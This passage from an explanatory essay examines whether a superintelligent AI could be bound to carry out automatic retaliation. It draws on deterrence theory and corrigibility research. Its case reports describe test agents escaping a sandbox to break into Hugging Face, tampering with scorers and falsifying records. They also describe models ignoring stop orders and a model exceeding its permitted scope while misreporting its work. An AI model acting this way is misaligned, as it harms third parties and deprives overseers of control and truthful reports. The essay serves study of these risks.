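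These numbers probably overstate how readily the models would use nuclear weapons in other settings. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so escalating helped a model win. The leaders' profiles resembled those of early Cold War leaders, and one described a leader with a high tolerance for risk. Payne says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings.

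A newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), gave eight leading models scenarios written by experts on four areas of nuclear policy and ran each scenario repeatedly. Unlike in Payne's study, the models almost always avoided using nuclear weapons, though they chose nuclear threats far more often. The difference may come from the format, since Payne's models played long games in which earlier moves and lost territory built up pressure. It may also come from the use of different models.

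The models' answers often changed from one run to the next, and this finding is more relevant to automatic retaliation. The most escalatory models were also among the least consistent. Changing which country a model represented affected its choices more than adding sentences that urged a nuclear strike did.

A superintelligence might be far more consistent, and nobody would have to build a retaliation system out of a chatbot. But the break-even rule in the starting case allows at most one wrongful retaliation per 1,000 false alarms. A few dozen games can show that a model is dangerous, as Payne's perhaps did, but they are too few to distinguish a model that retaliates in one of every 100 false alarms from one that meets the standard.

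## Can an AI be told what counts as an attack, whom to punish and when to stop?

Even with perfect sensors, a retaliation system would need more detailed instructions than "Punish whoever attacks us." The instructions would have to specify what counts as an attack, how sure the AI must be, who is responsible, how much harm to do, and what ends the punishment. For each of these, the table gives a rule that is too narrow, a rule that is too broad, and a way to exploit each rule.

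| What the order leaves open | Too narrow | How to exploit it | Too broad | How to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an attack | Only acts that kill people or wreck property | Steal secrets, or cause slow failures that look like bad maintenance | Any unauthorised entry into a government computer | Trick a rival's amateur hackers into a trivial break-in |
| How sure to be | Act only when certain | Leave one clue that points elsewhere | Act against the likeliest suspect | Plant enough clues to make a rival the likeliest suspect |
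| Who is responsible | Only a government that provably gave the order | Hire criminals and write nothing down | Any country the attack came from | Route the attack through a rival's computers |
| How much harm to do | Exactly as much as the attack did | Take something worth more to the thief than its loss costs the victim | Enough that nobody ever tries again | Frame a rival and let the AI destroy it |
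| What ends the punishment | Stop after one strike | Absorb the strike and carry on | Continue until the attacker can't attack again | Fake new attacks to keep a war going between two enemies |

Governments have run into most of these problems without any AI. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts several cases. The Stuxnet worm disrupted Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, intruders took sensitive data from American military networks through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

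Richard Clarke and Robert Knake propose holding a government responsible for any cyberattack from its territory, whether or not it approved. This would give governments a good reason to police their own networks. In the 1998 case, though, the rule would have put responsibility first on the United Arab Emirates and eventually on the United States itself.

Waiting for certainty can also let an attack go unpunished. In the early 2000s, hackers took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from American military networks, in a breach later called Titan Rain. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes the lack of any retaliation to the difficulty of identifying who was responsible.

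A penalty that matches the damage may not deter an attacker who gains much more than the victim loses. Baliga and colleagues write that China used cyber espionage to get plans for the F-35 fighter from an American contractor, and then built a similar aircraft quickly and cheaply. The contractor still had its plans, so a penalty equal to the visible damage would have been close to nothing, while China's gain was very large.

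The rule for when the AI stops retaliating matters before an attack as well as after one. A country has no reason to give in if it will suffer just as much either way. But if the AI stops at the first apology, an attacker can plan to strike and then apologise.

A government could close some of these loopholes with words like "serious", "responsible" and "proportionate", but it would then leave the AI to decide what they mean.

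### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had ordered them to. OpenAI said in a technical report the next month that it had been measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their sealed test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on parts of Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

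An automatic retaliation system guarding Hugging Face would first have had to classify the break-in as an attack or not. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A rule that required damage would have missed the break-in, while a rule against all unauthorised access would have caught it along with many minor intrusions.

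The system would also have needed two separate standards of certainty, one for whether an attack had happened and one for who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. But Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it hadn't determined which model powered the agents, or whether that model was hosted by a company or free for anyone to download.

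Many of the clues led to innocent people. The agents had used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They stored stolen material in an account belonging to a customer of another company, which OpenAI doesn't name. They launched part of the attack from someone else's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. A system that punished the owners of those accounts and machines would have harmed other victims of the attack.

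Hugging Face did find one clue in its investigation that pointed in the right direction, the name of an OpenAI server. But a forger would plant that kind of clue, so a careful system might have discounted it.

Asking OpenAI wouldn't have helped at first. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruders had taken any of its data. Two days later an alert about a different test led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

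The culprit was identified a week after the intrusion ended, and only because it called the victim. A company that expected automatic punishment would have had much less reason to call.

Knowing the source still doesn't settle who was responsible. On 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal server. They fixed what they had found, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. This looks more like negligence than aggression, and a red line against attacks isn't meant to cover negligence. A penalty might still have made other companies more careful. But nobody had decided to attack, so although breaking into some of OpenAI's servers in return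 would have been proportionate, it couldn't have discouraged such a decision.

It is also unclear when the attack ended. The agents' activity fell sharply late on 13 July, before Hugging Face had said anything in public. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to retake control of one of OpenAI's own servers. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack, but kept copies in restricted storage. An AI told to keep retaliating "until the threat is gone" could reasonably have stopped on 13 July or 25 July, or not stopped at all.

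This was a break-in at a company, not an attack on a country, and OpenAI cooperated once it understood what had happened. A hostile government would have hidden its part. A superintelligence might have traced the agents sooner, but it would still have had to decide whether to punish a company for something its staff had failed to prevent.

### Deterrence when the evidence is poor

Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of deterrence with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one potential attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. The defender then decides whom to punish, if anyone, based on evidence that may point to the wrong attacker, suggest an attack that never happened, or fail to show a real one.

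In the model, an attacker's loss from punishment is 1. Attacking is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the gap between *p* and *q* described earlier, which is how much attacking raises the chance of punishment.

Punishing the guilty party earns the defender a benefit *y* between 0 and 1. Punishing an innocent party earns *y* − 1, which is a loss. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability *b*, punishing that suspect earns *y* − (1 − *b*) on average, so it is worthwhile when *b* is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, the defender has to be more than 75% sure that the suspect is guilty.

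The main finding is that attackers give each other cover. Suppose a certain kind of evidence follows country B's attacks four times as often as country A's. If the two attack equally often, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, this evidence makes B 80% likely to be guilty, and the defender punishes B. If A then doubles its attacks, the same evidence makes B only 67% likely to be guilty, and the defender holds back. B is now less likely to be punished, so it attacks more, which gives A more cover. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, and North Korea was a good choice because it was already a suspect.

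Better information usually helps in this model, but there are two exceptions.

| Change in what the defender can find out | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never increases them |
| Noticing more attacks and always identifying the culprit | Never increases them |
| Noticing more attacks, with the same accuracy about culprits | Never increases them |
| Missing an attack entirely, where the defender would otherwise have noticed it but not punished the culprit | Never increases them |
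| Noticing more attacks whose culprits are hard to identify | Can increase them |
| Refining evidence that was already strong enough for retaliation | Can increase them |

In one worked example, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then improves its detection and notices all of them, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. This makes the evidence against Saudi Arabia too weak to act on, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are then really Saudi, which weakens the evidence against Israel too. Iran ends up punishing neither country, and both always attack.

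The other exception arises when evidence is conclusive but often missing. In a second example, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is absent, analysts now think a false alarm is more likely than before, and the United States retaliates half as often. North Korea's chance of attacking rises from 25% to 33%.

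A defender could avoid this second trap by committing in advance to ignore the code's absence. More generally, Baliga and colleagues prove that a defender who can commit to a policy before any attack never faces more attacks than one who decides afterwards, and usually faces fewer. This result is the best theoretical support for a bound AI that takes uncertain attribution into account.

But the best policy to commit to can be harsher in some cases and more lenient in others. In a third example, the defender may see strong or ambiguous evidence of an attack. A defender that decides afterwards retaliates half the time in both cases. A committed defender retaliates 75% of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. Because the ambiguous evidence is equally likely with or without an attack, retaliating on it adds as much to *q* as to *p* and so can't deter. In *A Potent-but-Patient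 Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same three scholars recommend hitting back hard when an attack's origin is clear and showing forbearance when it isn't.

The committed defender should also concentrate on the attackers it can influence most, who may not be the most aggressive. Extra threats are wasted on a country that will attack anyway or whose attacks nobody can trace.

A bound AI could follow such a policy, but the model leaves out much of what makes the policy hard to write. It assumes that the defender knows how often each kind of evidence appears after each attacker's attacks, which no government knows for attacks that have never happened. It also assumes that punished countries don't hit back, so the question of when to stop never comes up, and that somebody decides to launch every attack, which wasn't true of the one on Hugging Face. If the policy were published, anyone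 who wanted to frame a rival would also know which evidence to fake to bring the heaviest retaliation.

### When the AI satisfies the wording

Even good rules can fail if the AI follows their letter but defeats their purpose, which AI researchers call specification gaming. Specification gaming led to the Hugging Face break-in. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

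Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. Some of the weaknesses couldn't be exploited, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared server, and about 1,200 eventually did. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one without breaking into anything.

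The agents then assumed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained this way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had no such check, and submitting the flag would have worked. Rather than submit it, the agents tried to swap the target program for an easier one, tamper with the scorer and falsify their own records. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, although the press initially reported that they were searching for the answers.

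A government might not be able to prevent such cheating by adding checks. The agents here planned a more elaborate deception in response to a check they had only imagined. If a retaliation system counted an attack only when three independent sensors confirmed it, an AI that benefited from confirmed attacks would have a reason to tamper with all three.

If designers train the AI by rewarding it for each attacker it punishes, it benefits from attacks. It might then let through an attack it could have stopped, provoke a nervous neighbour, or treat a minor intrusion as an act of war. Similarly, a few firefighters paid for each call-out have set fires to earn more.

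Rewarding the AI for preventing attacks creates the opposite danger. Suppose it loses 100 points for every attack on its country and 10 for every pre-emptive strike it makes. It estimates that a neighbour has a 15% chance of attacking and that a strike would remove this chance. It would lose 15 points on average by waiting and 10 by striking, so it strikes first. Its designers could raise the penalty for a strike to 50 points, but the AI might then do something they had forgotten to penalise, such as crippling the neighbour's power grid or bribing its generals. It could also stop recording attacks, which would improve its score without making anyone safer.

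Designers could instead reward the AI for following a fixed rule about when to retaliate, whatever the consequences. This removes the AI's incentive to create or pre-empt attacks. But its behavior would then depend entirely on the rule, so designers would still have to fill the five gaps in the original order.

### A threat that nobody should ever see carried out

If the threat works, nobody attacks and the AI never retaliates. This makes the behaviour that matters most very hard to train.

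The research group Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. Several AIs learn by playing a game against each other many times. They settle on a strategy called grim trigger, in which each cooperates until another cheats and then punishes the cheater forever. The threat is so severe that nobody cheats, so the punishment never happens during training and is never corrected for being too harsh.

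Two AIs could have identical training records and both look like perfect deterrents, even though one would respond to an attack by freezing the attacker's assets for a month and the other by waging war indefinitely.

Designers can stage attacks in simulation to see what the AI does. But to score its response, they would already need to know what counts as an attack, whom to punish and when to stop. If they penalise every response that looks excessive, they may also teach the AI not to retaliate at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk says researchers still need a clear account of when punishment is desirable and when it is spiteful, and good tests to tell the two apart. The records of such tests might also be unreliable. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the records it evaluated, although all the disguises it saw were small in scale.

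### Vengeance as a commitment device

An AI that wanted revenge would still have a reason to retaliate once the damage was done, when a calm AI, like a calm president, would see no point in it. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. Vengefulness is spite towards those who seem to have done wrong.

Vengefulness can work as a commitment device, because others are more likely to give way to an agent they believe will accept heavy losses to hurt anyone who crosses it. Some evolutionary theorists think humans evolved the urge to retaliate because others left vengeful people alone, which helped them more than the individual acts of revenge harmed them. The same pressure could make AIs vengeful if they learn by competing with each other, even if nobody intends it. But vengefulness only deters those who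 can detect it, and rivals would struggle to detect it in a superintelligence.

The human desire for revenge goes well beyond what deterrence requires. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a review of psychological research in which people chose punishments more to fit the offence than to prevent future ones. In laboratory games, people also took revenge on partners they knew they would never meet again. Some belief systems condemn sinners to eternal torment, which is hard to justify as a proportionate deterrent.

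An AI trained to want revenge on attackers might also come to want it against their allies, their descendants, or anyone who broke a minor rule. It might become more willing to fight, because a spiteful agent values the other side's losses and so would see a war that ruins both sides as less bad. It would be worse at negotiating an end to a conflict, and it would probably try to keep its desire for revenge, since agents generally work to preserve their goals.

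Ordinary choices in training could make this worse. An AI meant for war would probably practise in war games, and if designers keep whichever version beats the others, they reward harming opponents as well as performing well. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests scoring each AI on its absolute results instead, and removing vengeful examples from the human behaviour that AIs learn to imitate. It isn't confident that these measures would work on an AI whose goals had already gone wrong, and its account of how spite might arise is mostly theoretical.

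Removing an AI's spite may lead rivals to offer it worse terms, because they no longer expect it to hit back. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this effect would be fairly small, partly because rivals may not be able to tell how spiteful an AI is. But if they can't tell, vengefulness won't work as a deterrent either.

In principle, an AI could retaliate without wanting anyone to suffer. It would follow the policy it would have chosen before the attack, because having that policy deters attackers. Decision theorists call this reasoning "updateless". Such reasoning would avoid the worst features of vengeance, but the Center on Long-Term Risk expects it to be difficult to train, especially in AIs whose goals people can't control well.

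### Wouldn't a superintelligence know what its designers meant?

A natural objection is that a superintelligence would be too intelligent to misread its orders. It would know that "punish whoever attacks us" doesn't mean bombing Abu Dhabi for what three teenagers did. It could infer what its designers would want in cases they had never considered, probably better than they could explain it.

This is probably true, and it would help a great deal if the AI also wanted to do what they meant. But it could understand what they meant without wanting to do it. A good tax adviser, for example, understands exactly what a law is for and uses that knowledge to find ways around it.

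Training tends to teach an AI what its trainers want, whether or not it gives the AI the goal they intended. An AI that can predict what its trainers will approve of scores better, whether it cares about their purposes, the score, or something else that a good score helps it get. All three kinds of AI might behave the same way during training.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that an AI can understand what its designers intended and use that understanding to deceive them. METR found that the agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also knew how they were supposed to obtain the flag, since they put much of their effort into making it look as though they had obtained it that way. These were present-day models with reduced safeguards, and many had impossible tasks, so a superintelligence would not necessarily behave the same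 way.

Designers might try to give the AI the goal of doing what they meant. This is a reasonable aim, and ordinary AI assistants often do follow the spirit of a request. But the designers would still have to check that the AI had adopted that goal and not merely learned to act as if it had. They may also have had no definite intention for the AI to discover. Few governments, for example, have decided whether to treat a company as an attacker if its AI escapes.

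A government may also decide after an attack that it no longer wants the AI to retaliate. An AI that did what its makers currently wanted would then stand down, so the threat would again lack credibility. To make the threat credible, the designers would have to build an AI that retaliated even though it understood that they had changed their minds.

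## Could people still stop or correct it?

An attacker might turn off a retaliation system by bribing or threatening whoever holds the off switch, or by stealing the codes. If the system works only while its leaders keep it running, killing them may disable it. A system that nobody can turn off avoids these weaknesses, but it also can't be stopped after a false alarm.

The threat can still deter an attacker who might get access to the off switch. In the running example, an attacker holds back if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 25%. If the machine would otherwise retaliate 90% of the time, the attacker needs a better than 72% chance of getting the retaliation cancelled to go ahead. Bribery and theft would rarely be that reliable. The bigger problem is that an honest, calm president sees nothing to gain from retaliating after a real attack and may cancel without any bribe.

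Ideally, the switch would stop retaliation after a mistake but not after an attack. However, whoever controlled it would often not know which had happened, and every attacker would have a reason to call its attack an accident.

### Why an AI might resist its off switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI as one that, as well as shutting down when told to, never manipulates or deceives its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes sure that people can also correct any new systems it builds.

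Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay on, even if it doesn't fear death, because it usually expects to achieve more by continuing to run. A retaliation AI is a clear case, since it can't punish anyone once it is off.

Programmers could reward the AI for shutting down on request, but a reward that is too small or too large could give it a reason to manipulate them. Suppose the AI gets 100 points for carrying on and 60 for obeying a shutdown order, and expects its programmers to press the button half the time. Its expected score is 80. If it loses 5 points by misleading them but cuts the chance that they press the button to 10%, its expected score rises to 91. If the shutdown reward is 140 instead, the AI scores higher when someone presses the button, so it may behave alarmingly until somebody does. That could be worse than refusing to shut down if the AI controls weapons.

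If an AI values shutting down and continuing to run equally, it has no reason to use resources to influence the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues examined a method called utility indifference, which keeps the two values equal by compensating the AI for whatever it loses by shutting down. They found that the method creates other problems.

An AI that is indifferent to being shut down won't accept even a small inconvenience to make sure it still shuts down when told to. In one example, an AI writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site and has no reason to make the machinery stop when someone presses the AI's shutdown button. A retaliation AI might write the software for missile batteries in the same way. Pressing the button would then turn off the AI but leave the batteries running.

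The method also makes the AI plan as if nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 points to the AI on heads and nothing on tails. The AI builds a small arm that presses the button on tails. Because it assumes the button will stay unpressed, it plans as if the coin will land heads and values the toss at 10 points when it is worth 5. An AI that reasons like this could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

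Even "off" is hard to define. If an AI is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all its machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while making the site safe might take days. If a retaliation system had released a cyberweapon that was still spreading, somebody would need to steer or recall it after the AI was shut down.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proposed making AIs indifferent to how long they run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a test of this idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, in which simple agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to prolong the game. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently in whatever time they had, and chose more or less at random between a short game and a long one. Thorstad objects that they gave up coins they could have won by playing longer. This would be a bigger problem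 for a retaliation system, because a dead hand is meant to survive a first strike, and an AI that didn't care how long it ran would have little reason to do so.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is.

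Suppose the robot thinks a strike has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −30. On average:

- Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, if the human always knows whether the strike is a good idea and blocks it when it isn't.

The robot leaves its switch alone because it can learn from the human's decision. If the human chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 14*e*, so the robot still prefers to wait unless the human is wrong more than about 43% of the time.

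A robot that is certain about what the human wants has nothing to learn by waiting. If it is sure the strike is worth 10, acting yields 10, but waiting yields only 9 on average if the human wrongly blocks one strike in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot will defer only to a perfectly rational human. They give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. Their calculations for imperfect humans assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of errors.

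An AI with a fixed duty to retaliate would treat an order to stop as the kind of error it exists to prevent. Its designers have told it that punishing the attacker is right, and they built it because they expected leaders to lose their nerve.

Designers might try to make the AI certain of its duty to retaliate but uncertain about the facts. It would then stop if leaders told it that an explosion was a gas leak, but not if they said they had changed their minds. But leaders who had changed their minds could falsely claim that the explosion was a gas leak.

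Suppose the AI is 95% sure that an attack has happened, and that its leaders always report a mistake if there was one. If they would also falsely report a mistake after 80% of real attacks, the AI is still 94% sure after their report. If they would do so after only 1% of real attacks, its confidence falls to 16%. The AI can therefore rely on its leaders' word only if they would want it to retaliate after a real attack, and such leaders had little need to bind it.

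Soares and colleagues also doubted that uncertainty about goals would make an AI correctable. They imagined an AI that knows it should maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know how. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

Thorstad thinks the general case for expecting AIs to resist shutdown is weaker than its supporters claim. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something is going badly wrong, and an AI that cared about people's wishes would take it into account. His dog, for example, drops something disgusting when told to, even though it would rather eat it. He says the theoretical arguments imply catastrophic resistance only with further assumptions, such as that the AI cares very little about what people want.

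This is a reasonable objection to the general case, but it gives little reassurance about a bound AI. Such an AI has to disregard what people want when they ask it to stop, so its designers would deliberately build in the assumption that Thorstad finds missing.

### Four compromises

A time delay would give leaders a chance to cancel before the AI retaliated. An hour would probably have been enough to clear up the false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1995, but OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week after their incident ended to work out whose agents were responsible. The delay also makes the threat less credible, because the attacker could use the hour to destroy the system and the leaders' anger could cool. The attacker could also strike once and offer to stop there if the government cancelled in time. If nobody could cancel the retaliation and only new evidence could stop it, the threat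 would be more credible, but the AI alone would judge the evidence.

Several people could share the power to cancel. In the next table, each is assumed to have a 30% chance of being bribed or coerced by an attacker and a 90% chance of being available and agreeing to cancel after a genuine mistake, with all these chances independent.

| Who must agree to cancel | Chance that an attacker forces a cancellation | Chance of a cancellation after a mistake |
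|---|---|---|
| One person | 30% | 90% |
| All of three people | 3% | 73% |
| Two of three people | 22% | 97% |
| Three of five people | 16% | 99% |

Requiring three of five key-holders is better in both respects than relying on one person. But their decisions wouldn't really be independent. After a real attack, all five would face the same choice as the calm president, and might all cancel for the same reason. An attack that killed three of them would leave too few to cancel, even if the AI then blamed the wrong country. Three corrupt key-holders could also sell the country's deterrent, or refuse to stop a war that suited them.

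The AI's authority could expire unless leaders renewed it, say every 30 days, so a forgotten machine would eventually become harmless. But an attacker could strike the day before the authority ran out, or release a disease that nobody would recognise as an attack for weeks. If leaders renewed the authority daily for 30 days at a time, attackers would have no convenient date, but the government would still lose its deterrent once its leaders had been dead for a month. A rival could also demand that the government let the authority lapse, or a hijacker could keep renewing it. The AI would have a reason to influence the decision, since it can't fulfil its duty without authority. Each renewal would then raise the problem Soares and colleagues describe, in which a machine manipulates people's decisions about its off switch.

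The last compromise would let leaders switch the system off in peacetime but disable the switch once the AI detected an attack. This reduces the threat's credibility the least, because no one could be bribed to cancel the retaliation after a strike. It is also the least useful against false alarms, because an AI that mistakenly detected an attack would lock out the people who could correct it. A hijacker could fake an attack to lock out the owners, and an AI whose goal was to retaliate would have a reason to declare an attack early. An attacker could also use threats or bribes to get the system switched off before striking.

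A short delay combined with three-of-five cancellation looks like the best of these options for preventing mistakes. But people would then make the final decision whenever they had time to meet, so little of the automatic commitment would remain.

### An AI that already has the weapons

Owners might be unable to stop their AI, and somebody else might also take it over. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, published by the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that soldiers don't always obey. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful, so one corrupt commander can't count on the whole force.

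If perfectly obedient machines replace the soldiers, control of the force may end up at a few points, or even one. Torges says the danger rises even before control narrows to one point, because a handful of control points is easier to compromise than a thousand. He describes three threats: an outside hacker, an insider staging a coup, and a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what its makers intended.

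A retaliation AI would be vulnerable to hackers, insiders and its own misalignment. A hacker could set it off by faking the event that triggers it, without having to give it an order. An insider could add "armed rebellion" to the list of attacks it responds to, then describe a demonstration as one. Soldiers might refuse to fire on the crowd, but an AI built never to back down might not. A misaligned AI would normally have to obtain weapons before it could threaten anyone with them, but this one would already have them, along with legal authority to use them and instructions not to stop when its makers objected.

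Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. The first, integrity of command, means making sure that the force acts only on genuine orders, for example by authenticating them with cryptography. This could protect orders to switch on a retaliation AI or change its red lines. But automatic retaliation happens without a new order, and cryptography can't prove that an explosion was an attack.

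Containment limits how much of the force any one point of control has, and avoids weaknesses that all of them share. A government could give each of ten differently designed AIs a tenth of its weapons, so that a hijacker who captured one AI would get only a tenth. But if each AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing on a false alarm, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one fired would be about 1%. The wrongful strike would be smaller, but the country it hit might respond with more than a tenth of its own weapons.

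Soundness of command means checking the orders given at the top. More than one party might have to agree before the force acts, or those lower down might refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Torges expects commanders to support the other two safeguards, which protect their control, and to resist this one, which limits it. This safeguard is also hard to combine with a binding threat. If the AI refuses to strike near hospitals, for instance, an attacker can put its command post next to one.

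### How today's models respond to stop orders

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven recent models by inserting stop orders into records of unfinished computer work. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), Terminal-Bench 2 (working from a command line) and SWE-chat (real conversations with software developers). They tried six kinds of stop order at ten points in each record, making 63,000 tests in all.

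The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for the order's cryptographic signature to be checked. These options made it possible to distinguish a model that doubted an order was genuine from one that simply didn't stop. Overall, the models failed to comply in 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench tests, 1.4% of SWE-chat tests and 0.8% of SWE-bench tests.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In some of these, they hid false stop orders, which the models were supposed to ignore, in files and other data that the models read as they worked. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results.

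| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted order, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |

Without the check, the models that best obeyed their operators were mostly also the easiest for an impostor to stop. This is a small-scale version of the conflict between corrigibility and credibility. The trade-off isn't absolute, since DeepSeek did fairly well on both measures. The sample is also small, with 32 planted orders per model.

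A signature check would help a retaliation system reject forged orders. But a valid signature shows only that somebody used the right key, not whether they did so freely. The models also sometimes failed to comply after confirming that an order was genuine, and these cases made up about 61% of the failures to comply on SWE-chat.

Some models' stated reason for not stopping was to finish the job first. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because the budget was nearly exhausted, it treated the order as a reason to apply its fix quickly. In most failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the model kept working without refusing, so an operator who watched only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

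The tests give less evidence about motives. The models worked from recorded histories, and on the benchmark tasks nothing carried out their commands. In about a fifth of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion than resistance. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that in its own, much simpler test, a model's choice to keep running doesn't show a goal of self-preservation. It also mentions work by Potter and colleagues on models that act to preserve other models. Such behavior would matter in a retaliation system where several AIs guard one another.

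Thorstad raises similar doubts about an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models kept solving maths problems after learning that asking for the next one would shut them down. The experiment used a single task in which continuing did no serious harm. Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown in most of the models, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated it in the three models they tested by explaining exactly how to comply.

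Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the quality of 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of losing control. None of the studies did well on whether its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. They also left out cases in which people deliberately hand over control, as a government would by binding a superintelligence to retaliate.

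### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

News broke on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Both articles draw on a Wall Street Journal report.

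GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within permitted limits. A retaliation AI would need to push through damaged communications and enemy interference, and it might treat its own government's stop order as another obstacle.

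The UK's AI Security Institute had found related behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations the model completed an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it identified an action as outside its permitted scope but went ahead because it judged it harmless or not expressly forbidden. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have detected that it was in a simulation.

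OpenAI's response is partly reassuring because the company found the deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra and held the model back. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI will look for the cause and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. A government could test its retaliation AI in the same way, but only before making the commitment irrevocable.

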